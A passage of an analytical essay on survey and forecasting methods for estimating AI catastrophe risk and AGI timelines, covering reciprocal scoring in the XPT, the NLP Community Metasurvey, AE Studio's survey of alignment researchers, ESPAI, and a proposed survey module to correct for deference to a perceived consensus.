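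The forecasters ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, more than 40,000 that year. Later studies supported their view that banning large gatherings had little effect, but found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

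Only the forecasts that assumed no new policy can be compared with actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but deaths had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Karger and colleagues take the teams' agreement as a sign that the method produces stable forecasts. But the forecasters drew on published epidemiological models and news stories available to both teams, so the teams could have agreed by making the same mistake.

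After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about their strategies. Twelve said they had always reported their true beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. The temptation to misreport would be much greater for a researcher who put the risk of extinction at 30% and expected the median forecast to be 1%.

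### Lower risks from people who predicted others well

The XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Someone who put the risk at 30% could say so and still score well, as long as she predicted that most others would disagree. In the 2021 experiment, participants gave only one set of numbers, so they couldn't separate their own forecasts from their predictions of other people's.

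The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from all sources. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, but the fifth of them who predicted others best gave 0.088%. The top fifth of experts gave a median below 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. For an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, the top fifth of experts gave a median of 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole.

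The contrast between the best and worst predictors was even larger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, compares their forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100. Superforecasters in the top fifth gave 0.4% and those in the bottom fifth gave 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. These groups are small, since a fifth of the tournament's experts is fewer than 20 people, and a fifth of its AI experts is about six.

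*The Returns to Science* treats this pattern as a reason to trust the lower estimates. People who know what both sides will say plausibly understand both sides' arguments, and most of them decided that the risk was low.

A participant can predict a group's median without understanding anyone's argument. The XPT's briefing listed earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them 5%, so a participant who simply repeated that number would have come fairly close to the experts' median of 3%. Knowing the other participants may also have helped. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

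Projection could also produce the pattern. Suppose two superforecasters each assume that everyone agrees with them. The optimist puts the risk of AI extinction at 0.01% and the pessimist puts it at 10%. The superforecasters' median is 0.38%, so the optimist's prediction is off by 0.37 percentage points and the pessimist's by 9.62. If organizers measure errors in percentage points, such optimists can't miss by more than 0.38 points, because no prediction can go below zero. If they measure errors as ratios, the pessimist does slightly better, because the optimist's prediction is 38 times too low and the pessimist's is 26 times too high. The choice of scale could therefore affect who ends up in the top fifth.

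In their 2025 article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Projection would explain this, and would give these participants poor scores even if they had good reasons to worry. But they may also have overrated their arguments, if they wrongly expected skilled forecasters to find them convincing.

Organizers could test these explanations by ranking participants on how well they predicted others' answers about unrelated subjects, such as the price of hydrogen. If the best predictors on those questions also gave low estimates of AI risk, participants projecting their own views about AI onto others could not explain the link.

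A general tendency toward pessimism might still be responsible. *The Returns to Science* reports that participants in the most worried third on AI also gave a 0.14% chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption, killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Views on AI shouldn't affect estimates of natural risks, so at least one group was biased. The report suggests it was the worried group, because pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while superforecasters who are too optimistic find out when their forecasts fail. But that feedback comes from short-range questions and would not necessarily correct optimism about events that have never happened.

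### Does predicting peers show forecasting skill?

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call scores of this kind a "silver standard" and would trust them only when they reduce noise or bias in forecasts, or help predict real outcomes. There is good evidence that they do this on ordinary questions.

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews research on proxy scores. In one study, 175 people repeatedly forecast 11 events in politics, economics and public health. Those whose forecasts were further from the crowd's tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.66. When the researchers measured distance and error on different questions, the correlation was 0.44. Past accuracy predicts future accuracy about as well, with the review mostly listing correlations between 0.3 and 0.75. In another study, researchers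 compared pairs of forecasters on new questions. The one who had been closer to the crowd on 30 earlier questions was more accurate about 65% of the time.

Comparing forecasters with a crowd can measure their skill better than comparing them with outcomes, because outcomes depend partly on luck. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will score badly whenever it doesn't happen, but she will still score well against a crowd whose average is near 70%. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a study in which 894 people made both forecasts and meta-predictions. Scores that compared people with their peers measured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores based on outcomes. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that a few forecasters, or even a single one, selected in this way could come close to the accuracy of a much larger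 crowd.

Proxy scoring also appears to work for unlikely events. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring made forecasts of such events more accurate than forecasts made without incentives. Payment based on outcomes improved accuracy by about as much.

This evidence is of limited help in interpreting the XPT's top fifth. In the study of 175 people, the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. More importantly, Atanasov and Himmelstein note that proxy scores depend on the consensus being unbiased. If the crowd is consistently wrong in one direction, the people who share its mistake will get the best scores.

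### What the resolved questions showed about AI

The XPT's consensus about AI was wrong in a consistent direction, at least on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
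| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts gave these results a probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. A participant who exactly predicted the superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad would have been right about her peers' forecast but badly wrong about the result.

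LEAP's panelists probably made a similar mistake in 2026 about how long a software task AI could complete. All three groups expected AI to reach tasks of three to four hours by the end of the year, and METR measured just over three hours while the survey was still open. Each group could have predicted the others' medians almost perfectly without noticing that all three were too cautious.

The superforecasters' caution helped them more on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Across all 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The AI results are therefore evidence of a shared error about AI, but not evidence that superforecasters are less accurate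 in general.

The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. This weakens the argument for trusting people who predict their peers well. Accuracy is a more direct measure of forecasting skill, so if those people gave low estimates because they were better forecasters, we'd expect the more accurate participants to have given low estimates too. But accuracy on 38 questions is a noisy measure, so a modest relationship could still exist.

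A commenter on the Institute's announcement of the XPT pointed out that some forecasters with excellent records gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter named the group Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that people in the same community may influence one another.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. Such questions will show whether people who predicted their peers well in 2022 were also better at forecasting AI eight years ahead, though eight years is much shorter than the period to 2100.

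### Finding the consensus or looking beyond it

Reciprocal scoring is most useful if the main problem with AI surveys is carelessness. ESPAI asks busy researchers to fill in a quick questionnaire for a flat fee. In the 2021 experiment, people given a target spent more time and forecast better, even when the target was other people's forecasts. The instruction to predict another group is also easy to understand. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* concludes that most alternatives, including the truth serum, are so complex that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay.

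Reciprocal scoring also discourages wild answers, whereas pivoting can magnify respondents' mistakes about their peers. Participants in reciprocal scoring can learn within days how well they predicted the other group, so they can correct false beliefs about their peers.

If the main problem is anchoring on a perceived consensus, reciprocal scoring will make it worse. The vision researcher described earlier has evidence that supports 1% but expects her colleagues to say 10%. If she were paid to predict their answers, she would say 10%. If she then learned that their median was 5%, she would say 5%. In either case, her 1% would not appear in the data, and no later calculation could recover it.

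The truth serum can reward departures from the consensus like hers, and pivoting builds on them. They may be the only sign in a survey that the evidence everyone shares is misleading.

Organizers can avoid part of this conflict by asking respondents for both their own forecasts and predictions of others' forecasts, as the XPT did. The truth serum and pivoting need these meta-predictions anyway. Organizers could use reciprocal scoring to pay only for the meta-predictions, leaving respondents free to give their own forecasts honestly but with less incentive to work on them.

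But pivoting works only while respondents don't fully know what their peers think. If the respondents in the earlier example learned from feedback to predict their actual average of 10% instead of 14%, pivoting would leave the estimate at 10%, even though their private evidence still supported 2%. Organizers who want to use both methods should therefore collect all answers and predictions before telling anyone what the other group said.

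## AI surveys that asked respondents to predict their peers

The truth serum, the surprisingly popular rule and pivoting all need both respondents' own answers and their predictions of how others will answer. The XPT collected both, but few other surveys about AI have. The most detailed public results come from a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It asked whether an AI catastrophe was plausible but didn't ask for a probability, so its results show how well researchers know one another's views but can't be used to calculate a corrected estimate of the risk.

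### What NLP researchers believed and what they expected

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) report the results of this survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They advertised it in May and June 2022 through Twitter, Slack, WeChat and the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. They also handed out stickers at the ACL's Dublin conference, wrote personally to 568 of the most published authors, and gave $10 to charity for each respondent.

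Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. The published results cover only these 327, about 5% of the researchers who met that standard. Of the 327, 73% were academics. Americans made up 58%, compared with 35% of ACL members, and researchers from Asia and the Pacific were badly underrepresented.

Respondents agreed or disagreed, strongly or weakly, with 32 statements in six sections. They could decline to take a side, but there was no neutral option. At the end of each section, they predicted what percentage of the field's active authors would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). To average the predictions, Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint, so 20–40% became 30%. The table gives the four statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI)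 and large-scale effects of AI, followed by five others for comparison.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
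| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems can be solved with better data and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

The average prediction missed the actual figure by about 12 percentage points across all 32 statements, but by two points or less on three of the four AI statements. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers know AGI is controversial among their peers.

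That conclusion may give the respondents too much credit. Someone with no idea what her colleagues think will probably guess near the middle, and that guess will be right on a question that splits the field almost evenly. The average prediction for catastrophe, 37%, was well below half, but respondents seem to have guessed a little over a third for anything that sounded like a minority view, and for catastrophe this was correct. Nine of the 32 statements had average predictions between 35% and 38%, and none had a lower one, yet actual agreement with those nine ranged from 30% to 51%.

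Individuals also predicted much less accurately than the averages suggest. Michael and colleagues report in the longer 2022 version of their paper that people who were completely confident in their predictions missed by 20.9 points on average. The most accurate group, who were only slightly confident, missed by 18.5. Such errors can cancel in the average. On government regulation of NLP systems, the average prediction of 35% was fairly close to the actual 41%, but almost a third of respondents had expected less than 20% of the field to agree.

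Respondents were most wrong about scaling. They expected about half the field to believe that bigger versions of existing systems would be enough, but only 17% of them did. A few prominent advocates may have made the view seem common. The sample may also explain part of the error, since respondents were predicting the views of all active authors, including many in industry who didn't take part. But the shortage of industry researchers can't explain the gap on drawing more on other sciences, because even among industry respondents 68% agreed, far more than the predicted 53%.

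If researchers defer to what they think their colleagues believe, the scaling result is more worrying than the catastrophe result, because deference distorts the average only when they misjudge those beliefs.

Some respondents may have moved their answers away from the perceived consensus. Michael and colleagues suggest that answers partly signaled where a person stands relative to received wisdom. A researcher who thinks the field is obsessed with scale might exaggerate her disagreement to push it the other way. Her λ would be negative, and a correction for deference would move her answer further from her real view.

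The survey is also more than four years old. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that views on AGI and scaling might already have changed with the arrival of GPT-4, and perceptions of the consensus may have changed too.

### Alignment researchers and AGI within five years

AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, put similar questions to a group much closer to the debate about AI risk. In Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, about 125 alignment researchers rated their agreement with statements that began "I think". They later rated the same statements reworded to begin "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes". Nearly all the researchers came to the survey through a LessWrong post, and AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent.

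Most of the researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did. They also expected their peers to regard research that advances AI's capabilities as incompatible with alignment work, when most peers did not. They overestimated, by a factor of about 2.5, how highly the community values intelligence compared with qualities such as work ethic and collaboration. But they predicted quite accurately which research directions their peers found promising. Researchers see what their colleagues work on, which may be better evidence of those colleagues' priorities than of their timelines.

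The false consensus effect can't explain the error about AGI. If respondents had projected their own views onto their peers, a group that mostly didn't expect AGI within five years would have predicted that others didn't either. Their idea of the consensus must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the colleagues who talk about timelines most, who may also expect AGI soonest.

If these researchers also deferred to the consensus they perceived, their stated timelines were shorter than their independent impressions, and correcting for this should make the forecast later. AE Studio's data can't show how much later, because someone who expects AGI in six years and someone who expects it in sixty would both disagree that it will arrive within five.

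The peer question was also ambiguous. A researcher might have answered that the community "somewhat agrees" because she thought 60% of her colleagues expected AGI within five years, or because she thought every colleague leaned slightly that way. The surprisingly popular rule requires a predicted share for each answer, which the metasurvey collected but AE Studio did not.

### Peer questions in ESPAI and LEAP

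AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the first round of ESPAI, asked a simpler question about peers. Some participants were asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The options were "a lot", "a moderate amount" and "not much". More than half chose "not much", although the forecasts varied widely. AI Impacts concluded that researchers don't seem to realize how much they disagree.

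Some of them may have been right about their own position, though. However widely forecasts are spread, half of them lie between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a researcher there could reasonably say that she was close to typical. Others may have been thinking of the colleagues they knew. Combined forecasts put the date 30 years away for researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years away for those who had studied in North America, so a researcher from either group could be close to her own colleagues but far from the rest of the field.

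The answers can't be used to correct the forecasts, because they don't show whether a researcher thought her peers expected earlier or later dates. They also don't show whether she had deferred to her peers. A researcher who moved her forecast toward the consensus would say "not much", and so would one who assumed everybody agreed with her.

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published respondents' own probabilities of an AI catastrophe alongside their predictions of their peers' probabilities. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closest, with a question about the speed of AI progress. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of progress. The average expert expected 23%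 to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which leaves about half for moderate.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes the chance that progress will be rapid from the share of panelists who will say that it was. For example, one panelist might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that "moderate" will get the most votes. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first gives "rapid" almost no chance of getting the most votes.

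Organizers can score answers to this question in 2030, when the panel votes. But the answers can't be used for pivoting or the surprisingly popular rule today, because those methods compare predictions with the answers people are giving now. LEAP could make both methods usable by also asking panelists which scenario they consider most likely, and what share of the panel will choose each scenario in that same survey.

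### Applying the surprisingly popular rule

The metasurvey allows such a comparison. The surprisingly popular rule selects the answer whose actual share of responses exceeds its predicted share. The table shows the calculation for the four AI statements, in percentage points.

| Statement | Agree: actual − predicted | Disagree: actual − predicted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a priority | 58 − 56 = +2 | 42 − 44 = −2 | Agree |
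| Recent models are steps toward AGI | 57 − 57 = 0 | 43 − 43 = 0 | Tie |
| Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is plausible | 73 − 57 = +16 | 27 − 43 = −16 | Agree |
| A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36 − 37 = −1 | 64 − 63 = +1 | Disagree |

If the rule's assumptions held, the researchers' combined evidence would best support the reassuring answer that AI could plausibly transform society this century but could not plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war.

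The verdict on catastrophe, however, depends on a gap of one percentage point, which small changes could reverse. With 327 respondents, sampling error alone is about plus or minus five points. Respondents' predictions were also recorded as ranges. If their real guesses averaged two points below the midpoints, the average prediction was 35% and the rule would choose "agree". The mix of respondents matters too. Women made up a quarter of the sample, and 46% of them thought a catastrophe plausible. If they had made up a third, overall agreement would have been about 37%, enough to close the gap.

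The 16-point gap for societal change is too large to be sampling error, but it may say more about how people guess than about AI. Nine of the 32 statements had at least 70% agreement, and respondents underestimated agreement with all nine, by between 14 and 29 points. When people's guesses stay near the middle, almost any large majority will be larger than predicted. The rule then repeats the majority's answer, which it did for 26 of the 32 statements. It overruled the majority on only three, two of them about whether certain kinds of research were on the wrong track and one about whether governments should regulate NLP. (The other three were ties.)

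A few of the statements will eventually test the rule. One is the forecast that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will clearly be inspired by work from the past half-century in linguistics or cognitive science. Respondents predicted that 42% would agree, but 61% did, so the rule favors "agree" by 19 points. Michael and colleagues found this surprising because even the most-cited systems of 2022 didn't seem to fit the description. If the forecast turns out to be false, the rule will have favored the wrong answer by a wide margin.

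The catastrophe statement cannot provide such a test, because "plausible" has no agreed meaning. The rule's proof assumes that one answer is correct and that respondents know how people would vote in each possible world. Two researchers with identical beliefs about AI could vote differently because one calls any chance above 1% "plausible" and the other only chances above 20%. Some respondents also objected to the comparison with all-out nuclear war and said they would have agreed with a milder version.

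For the same reason, 36% agreement doesn't mean a 36% chance of catastrophe, or any other particular chance. The metasurvey would get the same result from a field where every researcher puts the risk at 2% and 36% of them call that plausible as from one where 36% put the risk at 50% and everyone else puts it at zero. The average estimate would be 2% in the first field and 18% in the second. Many respondents probably had a fairly small number in mind, since 32% of those who expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world in future still considered a catastrophe plausible.

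ESPAI has better data for this purpose because it asks for probabilities. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. To apply the rule at that threshold, the organizers would only need to also ask, for each wording, what share of respondents people expected to answer 10% or more. If 38% gave such an answer and people had predicted 30%, the rule would place the risk at 10% or above. If they had predicted 50%, it would place the risk below 10%.

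No published study seems to have applied truth-serum payments, surprisingly popular voting or pivoting to estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe or to AI timelines.

### A survey that would supply the missing data

A module within ESPAI could collect the data these methods need. It would use ESPAI's existing question about extremely bad long-run outcomes, so that researchers could show respondents real results from an earlier round. The invitation should leave out the link to earlier results that ESPAI has included in the past.

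Each respondent would give her independent impression before the survey mentions anyone else's opinion. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with AI safety researchers in 2023 and early 2024, is a precedent. The interviewer asked people to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring to others.

The survey would then assign each respondent to one of four groups at random. One group would learn that the median answer in 2023 was 5%, and another that the mean was 9%. A third would see the number 9% in a true statement about something unrelated, and the fourth would see no figure. Everyone would then give an all-things-considered view, followed by a meta-prediction.

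In the group that saw no figure, the average all-things-considered view minus the average impression would measure how far deference moves the survey result. If impressions averaged 7% and all-things-considered views averaged 9%, deference would have added two percentage points. Organizers could calculate this difference without knowing λ or anyone's perceived consensus. The difference would miss any influence that respondents had absorbed years earlier and could no longer separate from their own thinking. It could also be too small if respondents felt awkward about changing a number they had just written.

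Comparing the groups that saw 5% and 9% would give an estimate of λ, as in the randomized experiment described earlier. Responses to the unrelated 9% would show how much of the shift is plain anchoring.

Each group could be much smaller than the 3,500 people estimated earlier if the survey asked for the impression first, because the organizers would then compare how much each person changed her answer instead of the answers themselves. If those changes had a standard deviation of five percentage points instead of 15, about 390 people per group would be enough to detect a one-point difference. The four groups would need about 1,560 people in total, a little over half the number who answered ESPAI in 2023.

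The meta-prediction would differ between groups. People who saw a figure would predict their peers' all-things-considered views, since those form the consensus they might defer to. People who saw no figure would predict the average of their peers' independent impressions, for pivoting, and the share of those impressions at 10% or more, for the surprisingly popular rule. This second group would not have seen a published result that could replace their own idea of what their peers think.

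The module should also include questions that can be scored within a year. The Forecasting Research Institute has already asked one, about the longest software task AI could complete by the end of 2026. ESPAI could write ten such questions and give each respondent two at random, asking for an impression, an all-things-considered view and a meta-prediction on each. With 1,560 respondents, each question would receive about 312 sets of answers.

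Once the results were known, organizers could check whether impressions or all-things-considered views had the more accurate average, and whether pivoting would have improved either average. They could also estimate the correlation between respondents' errors and use it in place of the assumed 0.1 when calculating ESPAI's effective sample size. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

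One year of results would not show whether a correction works, because the outcomes of ten questions about AI progress are correlated. If AI advanced faster than expected, most forecasts would be too low, and any correction that raised them would look successful. The organizers would need to repeat the exercise over several years, including some in which progress was slower than expected.

The times in the table are rough guesses. NLP researchers gave 64 answers and predictions in a survey meant to take about 20 minutes, or less than 20 seconds each. But estimating a probability of human extinction deserves more thought than choosing between "agree" and "disagree".

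| Element | What it identifies | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent impression | The average before respondents adjust for peers | 2 |
| Randomly assigned figure | λ, and how much of it is plain anchoring | 0.5 |
| All-things-considered view | How far deference moves the average | 1 |
| Meta-prediction | Perceived consensus, and the inputs for pivoting and the surprisingly popular rule | 2 |
| Two questions that resolve within a year | Correlation of errors, and whether corrections improve accuracy | 8 |

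At 13.5 minutes, the module is about as long as a whole ESPAI questionnaire. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives an estimated median of 12 minutes, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents to expect around 15. Giving everyone the module would double the length of the survey and probably lower the response rate, which is already only 15%. ESPAI already gives respondents random subsets of its questions, so the organizers could give the module to a little over half of the respondents in place of other questions. Dropping the two short-range questions would cut the module to under six minutes, but the organizers could then no longer use the survey to check whether the corrected answers were more accurate than the originals.
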